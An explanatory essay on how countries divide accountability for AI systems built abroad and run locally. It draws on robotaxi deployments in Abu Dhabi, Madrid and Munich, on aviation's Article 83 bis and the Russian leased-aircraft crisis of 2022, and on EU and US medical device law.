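# Allocating accountability when AI is built in one country and operated in another

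## What is divided when an AI system is built in one country and operated in another?

Cross-border accountability for AI concerns who answers for a system when a company in one country designs it and a different organisation in another country runs it. For example, a Chinese company writes the software for a driverless taxi, and a transport company in Abu Dhabi looks after the fleet. An American company trains a language model, and a Brazilian hospital uses it to build a triage tool for emergency patients. When such a system injures somebody, the victim, the two organisations and the authorities of both countries have to work out which law applies to whom, and whether anyone can enforce it.

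Responsibility was split across borders long before AI. Airlines fly aircraft leased from foreign companies, and surgeons implant devices made in foreign factories. AI differs mostly in degree. The developer and the operator can both keep changing how the system behaves long after delivery, sometimes in the same week and without telling each other.

Oweke argues in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* that countries' diverging AI rules make it harder for companies and governments to work by shared rules on attribution and responsibility when harm crosses a border. Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives the example of cancer-detection software that is trained on data from rich countries and then misdiagnoses patients elsewhere whose skin tones and disease profiles the data lacked. The essay gives no count of such cases, but the mechanism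 is plausible. The error originates in a training set in one country and affects a patient in another. The hospital using the software could have tested it on its own patients, though it probably could not have retrained it.

### The parties

The developer is the company that designs the AI system and first supplies it. The term is "provider" in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and usually "manufacturer" in product law. The operator is the company or public body that runs the system in its own service. The AI Act's term for the operator is "deployer".

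Someone, usually the operator or an engineering firm working for it, may also modify the system after supply. A large enough change legally counts as a substantial modification, which means that the system needs a new safety assessment or the modifier is held responsible as if it were the maker. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, call the line between developer and deployer a billion-dollar question because each role carries different duties and exposure to lawsuits. They also find the line blurry in practice, since many companies adapt a general model for one use.

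Two more parties exist largely so that the receiving country's authorities have someone within their jurisdiction to hold accountable. An importer is the local company that first places a foreign maker's product on the market. An authorised representative is a local person or company that the foreign maker appoints to deal with the authorities and, under some laws, to share its liability. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, an operator that buys directly from a foreign developer may well be the importer too.

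The regulator in the developer's country can inspect the developer's offices, but the accident happened on another country's roads. The regulator in the operator's country can examine the wreckage and the scene of the accident, but may have nobody to question who knows how the software works. The injured person may have no contract with any of these parties. A passenger has at least accepted some terms in an app, but a pedestrian has accepted none and may not know that the developer exists.

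### Four things that "accountability" can mean

"Who is accountable for an AI system?" can mean any of four questions, and the answer to each may be a different party.

One thing divided is the duty to prevent harm by testing the system, maintaining it, supervising it and taking it out of service when something looks wrong. The developer and the operator each have a share of this duty because they know different things. For example, the developer knows where the software failed in testing, and the operator knows that a particular junction floods every November.

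The power to change the system's safety-relevant behavior is also divided. This behavior is anything the system does, or stops doing, that changes the risk of harm, such as keeping to a speed limit, sounding an alarm at a set threshold or refusing a request. In practice, the power to change it belongs to whoever has the source code, the passwords and the digital keys needed to install new software. A law can forbid or order the use of that power, but a company without access to the software cannot carry out an order to repair it.

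The duty to report and explain covers telling an authority that an accident has happened and then explaining why. The operator will often know of the accident first, but the information needed to explain it may be in the developer's records, in another country and another language.

Finally, there is the duty to pay, which can fall on a party that did not contribute to the accident, as when an insurer compensates a crash victim. The payer may then have recourse, a right to recover the money from whoever caused the harm.

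It matters a good deal whether the same party pays for accidents, learns of them and can repair the software. If the operator pays for every accident but only the developer can repair the software, the operator has strong reason to want a repair but can only press for one as far as its contract allows. If nobody tells the developer about accidents abroad, it may not know the software needs repair.

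The burden may shift towards the operator whatever the law intends. Hacker and colleagues, writing about general-purpose models, extend the distinction between developers and deployers to whole countries. By their count there are perhaps two to four genuine "developer states", and most of the rest are "deployer states". A deployer state can write rules that bind foreign developers, as the AI Act and the EU's data protection law do. Enforcing those rules is harder, particularly for a small state, because the people who broke them and the assets that could pay a fine are usually abroad, while the local operator's staff and bank accounts are within reach. Hacker and colleagues see this as an opportunity, since a deployer state can get at least some compliance by regulating the companies it can reach. However, those companies may be unable to fix the fault.

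### Three ways to deliver a system

How much the developer can still do after the sale depends heavily on how it delivers the system.

A hosted system runs on the developer's own computers, and the operator uses it over a network. The developer can change it for every customer overnight, restrict what it will do, or withdraw it. If contracts and privacy law permit, the developer can also see what customers send and what the system returns. The operator decides what to use the system for, what instructions and documents to give it, and whether a person checks the output before it is used. The operator generally cannot keep using a version after the developer has retired it.

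Other systems run on the operator's equipment, and the developer sends updates remotely. Driverless cars mostly work this way, because they have to keep working when they lose their signal. The developer normally keeps the source code and the signing keys, so the operator can adjust only the settings the developer exposes. Whether the operator can delay or refuse an update depends on the engineering and the contract. These also determine, long before the first accident, whether a car stores its records, sends them to the operator, sends them to the developer, or does all three.

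With open weights, the developer publishes the model files, and anyone can download, run and alter them. The developer can issue a corrected version and a warning, but it cannot make anyone install the correction and may not know who is running the old version. Its licence may forbid certain uses, which gives it a legal claim against users it can identify but no technical means of preventing those uses.

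Real services mix these. A self-driving taxi may run on software installed in the car but rely on remote help from the developer in situations the software cannot handle. While the developer is helping, it is taking part in the operation. An operator can also download an open-weight model, alter it and offer it to others over a network, which gives the operator most of the powers a developer has over a hosted system.

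### Driverless taxis in Abu Dhabi, Madrid and Munich

On 26 November 2025, WeRide, a Chinese developer of driving software, began commercial service in Abu Dhabi with no company staff in the cars. The vehicles are Level 4, the industry's grade for cars that drive without human help within a defined area and set of conditions.

WeRide's robotaxi service in Abu Dhabi needed approval from two layers of government. According to Uber, WeRide's robotaxi obtained a federal permit in October 2025, and the Integrated Transport Centre, Abu Dhabi's transport regulator, then granted the operating licence to WeRide and Tawasul, a local fleet operator. Those two companies run the service jointly, and passengers book through Uber's app. WeRide (2025) gave the same account. The Integrated Transport Centre's *Abu Dhabi Becomes the First City in the Region to Begin Commercial* (2025), a statement of 13 November,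 instead describes the developer, WeRide, as undertaking the operations "in collaboration with" Uber and Tawasul, and does not identify Tawasul as a licence holder. The same statement announced a second permit, under which a local company, AutoGo–K2, undertakes the operations and the Chinese developer Baidu collaborates.

By the companies' own account, WeRide is both the developer and one of two operators. WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), its more recent results for the third quarter of 2026, suggests a cleaner split. Outside China, it says, WeRide concentrates on driving technology and remote support, while local partners invest in the fleets and handle the other operations. It puts the company's Middle East fleet at about 600 robotaxis, up from about 400 at the end of July. The filing summarizes WeRide's work abroad in general for investors, and does not establish who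 is accountable for what under the Abu Dhabi licence. It also shows that "the developer's country" can be imprecise, since WeRide tests and runs taxis in Guangzhou, is registered in the Cayman Islands, and lists its shares in New York and Hong Kong.

Abu Dhabi's regulator, the Integrated Transport Centre, has announced a digital platform on which it tracks the vehicles live and logs incidents immediately, so it need not wait for an operator to report them. Live tracking can establish where a car was and that it hit something, but the developer's records are needed to explain why the software took that path.

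WeRide's next arrangement with Uber is in Madrid, where the company aims to start commercial service by the end of 2026. WeRide supplies the technology, Uber brings the passengers and a company named AVOMO runs the local fleet, according to Monika (2026) in *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026*. Sources differ on who holds the Spanish permit, so a lawyer for an injured pedestrian would want to see the permit itself. Monika reports that WeRide said it had obtained the permit. Popa (2026), in *WeRide and Uber get Spain's first Level 4 driving permit*, credits WeRide and Uber, and says the supervised fleet has 20 vehicles. In its quarterly results, WeRide wrote that it had obtained the permit together with Uber and AVOMO.

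Munich is at an earlier stage. In September 2025, Uber and Momenta, another Chinese developer, announced that they would test there the following year, using Momenta's driving technology on Uber's platform (Momenta, 2025). In July 2026, Momenta (2026) reported that Germany's federal motor transport authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), had approved it to test Level 4 vehicles in cities across the country. The KBA publishes a list of such permits (AEE Mobility, *Momenta Receives Nationwide L4 Testing Approval from the German KBA*), so anyone can check who holds one.

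The pilot opened to passengers on 18 November 2026. *Uber, Momenta launch Robotaxi pilot operation in Munich* (Monika, 2026) reports that it covers much of northern Munich, that rides are free, and that every car carries a trained safety operator. Only selected Uber customers can take part, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Robotaxis* (2026). Neither Momenta's July statement nor Monika's report identifies a separate fleet manager or the safety operators' employer. The employer's identity matters because the safety operator is the person in the car who could brake.

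| City | Driving software | Permit | Fleet | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi, driverless since November 2025 | WeRide | Federal: WeRide's robotaxi. City: WeRide and Tawasul, by the companies' account | WeRide and Tawasul | Uber |
| Madrid, service due by the end of 2026 | WeRide | WeRide, jointly with Uber and AVOMO by its own account | AVOMO | Uber |
| Munich, pilot since 18 November 2026 | Momenta | Momenta, for testing | No separate manager named | Uber |

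Uber appears in every row, although it neither develops the system nor, by these descriptions, manages the fleet. It is still the only company that most passengers will have heard of.

The permits also complicate the argument of Hacker and colleagues that states have trouble reaching foreign developers. In all three cities the foreign developer holds the permit or a share in it, so a developer that ignores the host authority can lose access to the roads. Momenta also has its European headquarters in Böblingen and an office in Munich. This kind of control is easy on public roads because governments already decide who may drive on them. A hospital can use a hosted model from abroad without any comparable permit for the developer. With open weights, there may be no continuing relationship with the developer that a regulator could threaten to cut off.

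### A running example

Suppose developer D, in country A, supplies 200 driverless taxis to operator O, in country B. D's engineers, test records and most of its money are in country A. The driving software runs in the cars, D can send updates over the mobile network, and O may adjust a panel of local settings.

Country B's streets are narrower than the ones on which D trained the software, and the taxis keep getting stuck behind delivery vans, so O reduces the gap a taxi must leave when passing a parked vehicle. This works well for some weeks. D then sends all its customers an update that changes how the software predicts the movements of people who are half hidden. D tested the update with its factory settings, and O had tested its narrower gap on the earlier software, so nobody had tested the two together. A few days later, a taxi passing a parked van strikes a pedestrian who steps out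 from behind it.

The cause might be the narrower gap, the update, or the combination. It might be a dirty sensor that O should have cleaned. It is also possible that no car, and no human driver, could have stopped in time. Before anyone knows which, the accident raises these questions:

- Was O entitled to change the gap, and did the change make O answerable as the maker? Could O have refused D's update, or D have blocked O's setting?
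- Must O compensate the pedestrian even if it was careful?
- Must D compensate the pedestrian, and if O has already paid, can O recover the money from D?
- Which country's courts can hear the claim, and will a court in country A enforce a judgment from country B?
- Who has to report the accident, to which authority and how soon? Will D's customers in other countries, who received the same update, hear of it?
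- Who investigates, and can the investigators obtain records that D keeps in country A?
- How would the answers differ if O had built its service on a general-purpose model that it had adapted itself?
- Could countries A and B have settled any of this between them before the first taxi arrived?

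## How do countries divide the oversight of a leased aircraft?

Civil aviation has long dealt with the problem that countries A and B face with D's taxis. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that governs international civil flying, assigns safety duties to particular states. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that administers the treaty, sets out the details in technical annexes.

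A leased airliner can involve four countries. Until 2022, a Russian airline might fly a Boeing owned by an Irish leasing company and registered in Bermuda. Russia, Bermuda and the United States, where Boeing designs its aircraft, all had safety duties connected with the aircraft, but Irish ownership alone gave Ireland none.

### Three states and two kinds of lease

The State of Registry is the country where the aircraft is registered and whose nationality mark it carries. An aircraft can have only one valid registration at a time. The State of the Operator is the country where the airline has its principal place of business. It normally issues the air operator certificate, which licenses the airline to carry passengers or cargo. The State of Design is the country with jurisdiction over the company responsible for the aircraft's design. For an Airbus, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency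 fills this role on behalf of its member states.

Under a dry lease, the customer airline supplies its own crew. ICAO (2005), in a study of how liberalised air travel affects safety oversight, explained that the customer's country is always the State of the Operator under such a lease. Under a wet lease, the aircraft comes with a crew and generally flies under the lessor's operator certificate, so the lessor's country is the State of the Operator. Sometimes a wet-leased aircraft flies under the customer's certificate instead. The customer's authority must then ensure that pilots with another country's licences meet its own rules, and some authorities refuse to allow this arrangement.

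The distinction depends on who supplies the people in control, which makes a driverless taxi hard to classify. D supplies no drivers, so its deal with O looks like a dry lease. If D's staff also guided stuck taxis remotely, D would be supplying something like part of a crew.

### The duties that come with registration

The 1944 treaty put most of the duties on the State of Registry. Few aircraft were leased at the time, as von Erlach (1990) points out in *Public Law Aspects of Lease, Charter and Interchange of Aircraft*, so the drafters had little reason to plan for aircraft registered in one country and operated by an airline from another. Four of the treaty's articles are relevant here.

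| Article | What the State of Registry must do |
|---|---|
| 12 | Make sure that its aircraft follow the rules of the air wherever they fly |
| 30 | License the aircraft's radio and the crew members who use it |
| 31 | Issue or validate the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness |
| 32(a) | Issue or validate the licences of the pilots and other flight crew |

The State of the Operator supervises the airline. Suppose an airline in country B dry-leases an aircraft from country A's register. B checks that the airline has a proper maintenance organisation and that its pilots stay competent. A decides whether this particular aircraft is fit to fly, and must issue or validate the pilots' licences. An airline that leases from three registers deals with three airworthiness authorities, and its pilots may need a licence or validation from each country.

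ICAO thought good procedures could handle most of these cases, but saw the split in oversight as a possible weak point. Some aircraft rarely or never return to the country that registered them, so that country's inspectors have to travel or rely on somebody else's. Its study distinguished owners who choose a foreign register for tax reasons from those who choose one for its light supervision, and called the second group a major safety problem.

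Inspectors in other countries can catch only some of the problems that the country of registry misses. Article 16 of the Chicago Convention lets a country search a visiting aircraft and read its documents, but an aircraft with a valid certificate of airworthiness may have developed faults since the certificate was issued.

### How Article 83 bis moves those duties

In 1961, delegates at a conference in Guadalajara asked ICAO to study the safety problems of aircraft registered in one state and operated from another. According to von Erlach, an ICAO subcommittee decided the matter was not urgent. It also heard that states might be reluctant to start on an amendment because ratification would take so long.

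In the early 1970s, ICAO's Council then took a weaker step, adding a note to three annexes that urged any State of Registry that could not do its job adequately to delegate the work to the State of the Operator. The note did not change any country's legal duties, so the State of Registry was still responsible if the other state's inspectors missed a fault, and other countries did not have to accept the State of the Operator in its place.

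Meanwhile, leasing became a large business. Guinness Peat Aviation, one of the two main leasing companies, grew from about 20 aircraft in 1983 to 165 by early 1989, and had ordered another 308.

ICAO's Assembly adopted Article 83 bis in 1980. ICAO's *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1980) required 98 ratifications for the article to take effect. It came into force only on 20 June 1997, so the warning about slow ratification was right. *Article 83 bis and the Registration of Aeronautical Agreements* (Vaugeois, 2026) reports that 182 of ICAO's 193 member states were parties in February 2026.

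Even after the two states ratify the protocol, every duty stays with the State of Registry until they reassign it in a specific agreement, according to ICAO's *Safety Aspects of Economic Liberalization and Article 83 bis* (2015). For the airline in country B, the process works as follows.

1. A and B check that the arrangement qualifies. The aircraft must be on A's register, and an operator based in B must be flying it under a lease, a charter, an interchange (in which airlines share aircraft) or something similar. ICAO's 2015 paper recommends the article mostly for long dry leases, since a short lease may end before the paperwork has been worth the trouble.
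2. A assesses whether B can do the work. This matters because B will apply its own law to the duties it takes over, as Turcot, in *Using ICAO's Enhanced Tools for the Implementation of Article 83 bis*, notes. Both countries also need national legislation that allows the transfer.
3. They choose the duties. A can hand over everything under Articles 12, 30, 31 and 32(a), or only some of it. For instance, it might transfer crew licensing but keep airworthiness. Nothing outside those four articles can move, so the investigation of accidents, which comes under Article 26, stays where it was.
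4. They sign an agreement that identifies the operator, the individual aircraft and the duties transferred. It also gives the duration and the terms for ending the arrangement.
5. They tell other countries. Either state can register the agreement with ICAO, which publishes it, or one of them can notify the authorities of the countries concerned directly. Until then the transfer has no effect on third countries.
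6. The airline carries a certified summary of the agreement on board, so that an inspector at a foreign airport can see which country should have issued each document.

After these steps, other parties to the protocol must treat B as the state responsible for the transferred duties, though the few countries outside the protocol need not. Under the article, A "shall be relieved of responsibility" for those duties, which is why ICAO insists on the word "transfer". A transfer makes B answerable for its own work, whereas under delegation B's inspector does A's work and A remains answerable. Learmount reported in *Flight International* in the 1990s that leasing companies expected transfers to be clearer and less bureaucratic, and that the British transport department welcomed them for letting states take full responsibility.

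However, A keeps some responsibilities as the State of Registry. Vaugeois lists monitoring B's oversight among them, along with A's duties when the agreement ends. B has to report to A and cannot pass the transferred duties to anyone else without A's consent. This seems sensible, since A may get the aircraft back, but it means A still has to do some work on duties it is no longer responsible for.

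States have been slower to sign these agreements than to ratify the protocol. By March 2005, ICAO knew of 114 agreements in force, involving only 34 states. By October 2015, it had registered 365, including some that had since ended. ICAO registers whatever agreements states send, because it has no legal authority to review their substance. A working group of its Legal Committee found nothing wrong with the article's wording. According to ICAO's 2015 paper, the group attributed the difficulties to some governments' poor understanding of the article and of leasing.

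The article transfers duties only between governments. The airline must still maintain and fly the aircraft safely, and a transfer does not determine who compensates a victim.

### Who may alter the aircraft

Article 83 bis does not cover an aircraft's design, which the State of Design approves once for the whole model by issuing a type certificate to the company responsible. The State of Registry then certifies each aircraft that matches that design and is in a condition to fly safely.

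The holder of the type certificate, such as Boeing, cannot change the airline's aircraft on its own authority. It can recommend an improvement, but the airline may normally decline. If a defect makes the model unsafe, the aviation authority in the State of Design issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or restrict the aircraft. It sends the directive to the countries that have told it the model is on their registers, and each country adopts the directive or decides on its own action. The airline then does the required work by the deadline or stops flying the aircraft.

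Airlines must also report faults back to the type certificate holder, so a crack that a mechanic finds in one country can lead to inspections in many others. Small registries often have to rely on the State of Design's judgement, and this reliance became controversial after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Other companies can alter an aircraft too, but a major change needs approval, even if the type certificate holder makes it. Under American rules, a change is major if it could appreciably affect the aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability, handling or anything else that bears on airworthiness. For a major change, anyone other than the type certificate holder must obtain a supplemental type certificate by showing that the altered aircraft still meets the safety requirements. For example, Israel Aerospace Industries converts Boeing passenger jets into freighters under such certificates.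 The holder of a supplemental certificate must report failures in its modification and provide instructions for maintaining it. If a change is too extensive for a supplemental certificate, the altered aircraft needs a new type certificate.

When another country certifies a change to an aircraft, the State of Registry still has to accept the certificate for aircraft on its own register, often by relying on an agreement with the authority that issued it.

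American supplemental certificates also commonly require the installer to establish that a new modification is compatible with those already on the aircraft. Two modifications that are safe separately may be unsafe together, so somebody has to look at the actual aircraft. Nobody made this check on D's taxis before O's narrower passing gap and D's update ran together. Under aviation's rules, both changes would probably have counted as major, and neither company could have put its change into service just because it had the password.

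### Who pays after an accident

A passenger on an international flight will usually claim against the airline. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, the airline is liable for death or bodily injury caused by an accident on board or during boarding or disembarking. Up to 151,880 special drawing rights (a unit based on several currencies, here worth a little over US$200,000), this liability is strict, meaning that the airline cannot avoid it by proving that it took care. Above that sum, the airline can avoid paying if it proves that it was not negligent or that somebody else alone caused the harm. The convention does not stop the airline from seeking to recover what it pays from others, including the manufacturer.

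The convention does not cover people on the ground, whose claims mostly depend on national law. In Britain, they can recover damages from the aircraft's owner without proving negligence. But if the owner has leased the aircraft out without crew (a dry lease) for more than 14 days, the airline is liable instead.

American federal law protects lessors more directly. Under section 44112 of title 49 of the United States Code, an owner, a secured lender or a company that leases an aircraft out for at least 30 days is liable for injury or damage only if it has "actual possession or operational control" of the aircraft. Congress passed the first version in 1948 so that fear of lawsuits would not discourage aircraft finance.

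The older wording covered harm "on land or water". In *Vreeland v. Ferrer* (2011), Florida's Supreme Court read this as protecting lessors only against claims by people on the ground, so it let a dead passenger's family sue the lessor under state law. In 2018, Congress removed "on land or water" and added "operational" before "control".

The argument for this protection is that a company that mainly supplies finance can do little about how an airline flies. The drawback is that the victim loses a defendant who may have more money than the airline, though compulsory insurance reduces this problem if the cover is large enough and the insurer pays. The statute does not protect a manufacturer merely for being the manufacturer, so D could not rely on the comparison with a lessor for faults in its own software. D could also still update the taxis, which would make it awkward to argue that it had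 given up control.

Leases deal separately with the loss of the aircraft. *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), a judgment of the High Court in London, describes the usual arrangement. The lease requires the airline to insure the aircraft, typically with the lessor as an additional insured party. The lessor also buys its own policy, part of which pays if the airline's insurance does not. In 2022, the lessors of foreign-owned aircraft in Russia needed to rely on their own policies.

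### The Russian leases of 2022

In April 2022, Russia's airlines operated 1,160 passenger aircraft, about 700 of them from foreign lessors. Most of the leased aircraft were on Bermuda's register, under an Article 83 bis agreement that Russia and Bermuda had made in 1999. The agreement moved some oversight to Russia, but FlightGlobal reported that Bermuda remained responsible for approving the aircraft as airworthy.

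After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the European Union, the United States and Britain restricted the supply of aircraft, parts and technical help to Russia. Lessors began terminating their leases and demanding the aircraft back. Their success depended largely on where each aircraft was. AerCap, a large Irish lessor, stopped one from leaving Turkey but failed to stop two others from leaving the Dominican Republic.

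On 5 March, Russia's aviation agency advised airlines to stop flying foreign-registered aircraft abroad because other countries might detain them. An export ban on aircraft took effect on 10 March.

Bermuda suspended the airworthiness certificates of its whole Russian-operated fleet late on 12 March. The Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority's *The Provisional Suspension of Certificates of Airworthiness, of Those Bermuda Registered Aircraft* (2022) gives reasons that show how many other parties the certificates had depended on. Sanctions and safety advice kept Bermuda's inspectors out of Russia. Repair firms in the EU could no longer properly support the aircraft, and suppliers could not sell parts for them. Sanctions also barred Airbus, Boeing and other type certificate holders from sending the safety data that international standards require them to provide. Some airlines were still flying aircraft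 whose leases had ended. The Government of Bermuda's *Impact of the Sanction Regime against Russia* (2022) put the number of aircraft affected at more than 700.

Russia responded by taking over Bermuda's role. According to Butcher's chronology, President Putin signed a law on 14 March that let the Russian aviation agency certify foreign-leased aircraft, and Russia announced the next day that it was suspending the 1999 agreement. A decree of 19 March allowed airlines to put the aircraft on the Russian register without the lessor's consent or proof that the old registration had ended. Within days, the transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, told legislators that Russia had transferred almost 800 aircraft and lost 78 through detentions abroad. He said Russia would keep the rest because giving them up would leave the country without aviation.

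The same aircraft now had two registrations, and the two registries disagreed about whether it could fly. Under Article 18 of the Chicago Convention, an aircraft cannot be validly registered in two states at once. A Russian statement quoted by the aviation magazine Airways argued that Bermuda should remove the aircraft from its register. Bermuda and Ireland said they would remove aircraft only at the owner's request. Bermuda had the better legal case, because the treaty also requires a change of registration to follow national law, and the owners had not agreed to a change.

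ICAO's Council sided with the original registries, but its powers were modest. It warned its members in March and asked Russia how it was making sure that aircraft had left their old registers. Russia supplied no evidence, so on 15 June ICAO declared a significant safety concern, its auditors' formal warning of an immediate risk. A week later, the Council found that Russia had infringed the convention, and it referred the matter to the Assembly. According to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, ICAO had given Russia 90 days to end the double registrations, and several hundred aircraft were still on both registers when that period ended on 14 September.

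Other governments could have kept the aircraft from flying internationally, but some evidently let them in. ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022) reproduces evidence from 19 member states about particular flights after the suspension. Ural Airlines flew Bermuda-registered Airbuses to Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan, and Aeroflot flew one from Sri Lanka to Moscow as late as 6 June. The list comes from Russia's opponents in the dispute and gives only examples, so it cannot show how common such flights were. But it identifies each aircraft and date, so it is fairly strong evidence that the listed flights happened.

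A fuller transfer in 1999 would probably not have prevented this. If Russia had taken over airworthiness as well, Bermuda would not have needed to send inspectors. But Russian inspectors would still have needed data from Airbus and Boeing, and Bermuda would have had no certificates to suspend without first ending the agreement. Two states can divide these duties only while each can get what it needs from the other and from the manufacturer. Once that stopped, Russia decided whether the aircraft flew, because it physically held them.

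The agreement had lasted 23 years before the extreme test of war and sweeping sanctions, and the Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority still lists similar agreements with Azerbaijan, Tajikistan and Kazakhstan. This case doesn't show that such agreements usually fail. It suggests that they need a plan for what happens to the aircraft, and to the supply of safety data, if the two governments stop cooperating.

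The financial loss fell first on the lessors and then on their insurers. The London trial concerned 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, insured for more than US$4.5 billion. The insurers disagreed about whether the airlines had kept the aircraft for commercial reasons or because of an act of the Russian government (Judiciary of England and Wales, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims*, press summary, 2025). The judge decided that the lessors had lost the aircraft on 10 March 2022, when the export ban took effect, so the insurers covering war risks had to pay.

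*War risks insurers permission to appeal in AerCap Ireland Ltd v AIG* (2026), a note from the London barristers' chambers 7KBW, reports that three of those insurers won permission to appeal on 31 March 2026, partly on whether there had been a total loss. The court scheduled a separate trial for autumn 2026 on the lessors' claims under the airlines' own insurance. Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers* reports that the reinsurers in that trial argue that Russian law prevents the lessors from claiming directly under the airlines' policies.

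## How does medical device law hold a foreign manufacturer to account?

Medical device law depends less on cooperation between governments than aviation does, because the importing country can set its own conditions before it lets a foreign manufacturer sell there. The European Union requires a company inside the EU to take on some of the responsibility.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually known as the Medical Device Regulation, covers products from bandages to pacemakers, and software that its maker specifically intends for a medical purpose. The software's location makes no difference, so a diagnostic tool that runs on a server in California can be a medical device in France. General-purpose software does not become a device merely because a hospital uses it.

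European and foreign manufacturers have the same basic duties. They must manage a device's risks, evaluate it clinically, document its design and monitor it for problems after the sale. For riskier devices, they also need a certificate from a notified body, which is a certifier that an EU country has designated. But German inspectors don't have the power to visit a factory in Shenzhen as they would one in Bavaria.

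### The authorised representative

Under Article 11, a manufacturer outside the EU must appoint a single authorised representative inside it before selling a device there. They agree on a written mandate, which must give the representative at least certain tasks. The representative has to:

- check that the manufacturer has prepared the technical documentation and completed any safety assessment the device needs
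- keep copies for the authorities for at least 10 years after the last device goes on the market, or 15 years for implants
- give an authority the information it needs to judge whether the device complies
- pass on requests for samples, and make sure the authority gets them
- tell the manufacturer immediately about complaints and suspected incidents
- cooperate with the authorities on recalls and other corrective action
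- end the mandate if the manufacturer breaks its obligations.

The manufacturer cannot hand over to its EU representative central duties such as designing a safe device and evaluating it. This makes sense because the representative does not control the factory. But if a manufacturer outside the EU has not met its general obligations, the representative shares its liability for harm from a defective device. This liability is joint and several, so a victim can collect full compensation from either company.

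Suppose a Korean company sells an infusion pump through a representative in Dublin. The company ignores a known fault, and the pump injures a patient in Lyon. The patient could claim the whole sum from the representative, which would then have to recover the money from the company. But if the pump was defective even though the company had met all its obligations, this article would not make the representative liable. The patient would have to rely on other law, such as the product liability rules.

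This protection also depends on whether the representative can pay. Article 11 sets no minimum capital or insurance for representatives. Manufacturers must have "sufficient financial coverage" for their own potential liability, in proportion to the risk, the type of device and the size of the company, but the regulation gives no figure. A small consultancy could represent many manufacturers without being able to pay the damages from one serious defect.

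National authorities have a stronger threat, at least against a manufacturer that wants to keep its European customers. They can restrict sales of a device, withdraw it or recall it if the manufacturer will not cooperate or supplies incomplete documents. A representative that resigns over the manufacturer's conduct must tell the authority why, and the manufacturer needs a replacement before it can put more devices on the market. These measures do not repair devices already in hospitals if the manufacturer has gone out of business.

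### Importers and companies that change a device

Under Article 13, the importer separately checks that the device has its CE mark (the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU rules), the right labels and instructions, and an identification number where one is required. It also checks that the manufacturer has appointed a representative. These are mostly paperwork checks, and the importer does not have to repeat the manufacturer's tests.

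The importer must also put its own name and address on the device, its packaging or an accompanying document. It must keep a register of complaints and pass them on. If it has reason to believe that a device does not comply, it must not put the device on the market, and it must alert the authorities if the risk is serious. The importer of a hosted system may be hard to identify, because no product arrives at a port. The regulation still applies to devices offered online to people in the EU.

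Under Article 16, a company takes on the manufacturer's obligations if it sells the device under its own name, changes its intended purpose, or modifies it so that compliance "may be affected". An authority therefore does not have to prove that the modification made the device dangerous. A distributor can sell under its own name without taking on these obligations if it agrees with the original manufacturer that the label will identify that manufacturer, which stays responsible.

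A distributor does not become the manufacturer by translating the instructions or by adapting a device for an individual patient without changing its intended purpose. Hospitals can also make or modify devices for their own patients under lighter rules if no equivalent device on the market would meet those patients' needs well enough.

If D's taxis were medical devices, O would probably be their importer as well as their operator. O's liability for the narrower passing gap would depend on which settings D had assessed. If D had assessed every value on the settings panel, O would arguably have been using the product as designed. If the panel allowed values that D had never assessed, O might have taken on a manufacturer's obligations. It would then have to show that the altered taxi was safe, without the source code or D's test records.

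### The American agent

The United States also requires foreign device manufacturers to name a local contact, called a US agent, but expects much less of it. Under section 807.40 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the agent helps the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) communicate with the manufacturer, answers questions about the manufacturer's imported devices and helps to schedule inspections. If the FDA cannot reach the manufacturer quickly, it can give documents to the agent, and this counts as giving them to the manufacturer.

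The agent does not have to check the technical documentation, and the rule does not make it liable for defective devices. Knowing the agent's address therefore does little to help an injured patient.

The FDA relies more on its power over imports. It inspects factories abroad and can refuse entry to devices whose manufacturer will not let inspectors in. This approach works for a country with a large inspectorate and a market that few manufacturers would give up. A smaller country may benefit more from requiring a representative under its own courts' jurisdiction, although some manufacturers might decide its market is not worth the cost of appointing one.

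### Repairs, alterations and changes approved in advance

American device law also distinguishes servicing a device from remanufacturing it. Servicing returns a device to the safety and performance specifications that its original manufacturer set. Remanufacturing significantly changes those specifications or the device's intended use, and whoever does it must meet the FDA's requirements for manufacturers.

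FDA guidance from May 2024 applies this distinction to software. Reinstalling the manufacturer's program or installing an update from the manufacturer is normally servicing. But a hospital engineer who rewrites a ventilator's software so that staff can silence an alarm the manufacturer had made permanent is very likely remanufacturing the device, even if the hospital has a good reason, such as constant false alarms.

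The original manufacturer generally has to submit a new application to the FDA to make a significant change to an approved device. For AI software, this could mean an application almost every time the manufacturer retrains it. In December 2022, Congress addressed this by letting the FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is its current guidance on such plans for AI. A plan has three parts:

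1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make. It should state whether every device will get the same change or whether versions will differ between hospitals.
2. A protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining, the tests, the results a new version must achieve and the way it will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

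The FDA reviews the plan as part of an application for the device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new marketing application for each one.

Suppose a manufacturer sells software that watches the vital signs of intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain the software on data from more hospitals to reduce false alarms. Each new version must detect at least 95% of the unstable patients in a fixed set of test cases that the manufacturer keeps out of the training data. A retrained version detects 96% and gives a third fewer false alarms. The manufacturer records the results, updates the labelling as the plan requires and releases the new version.

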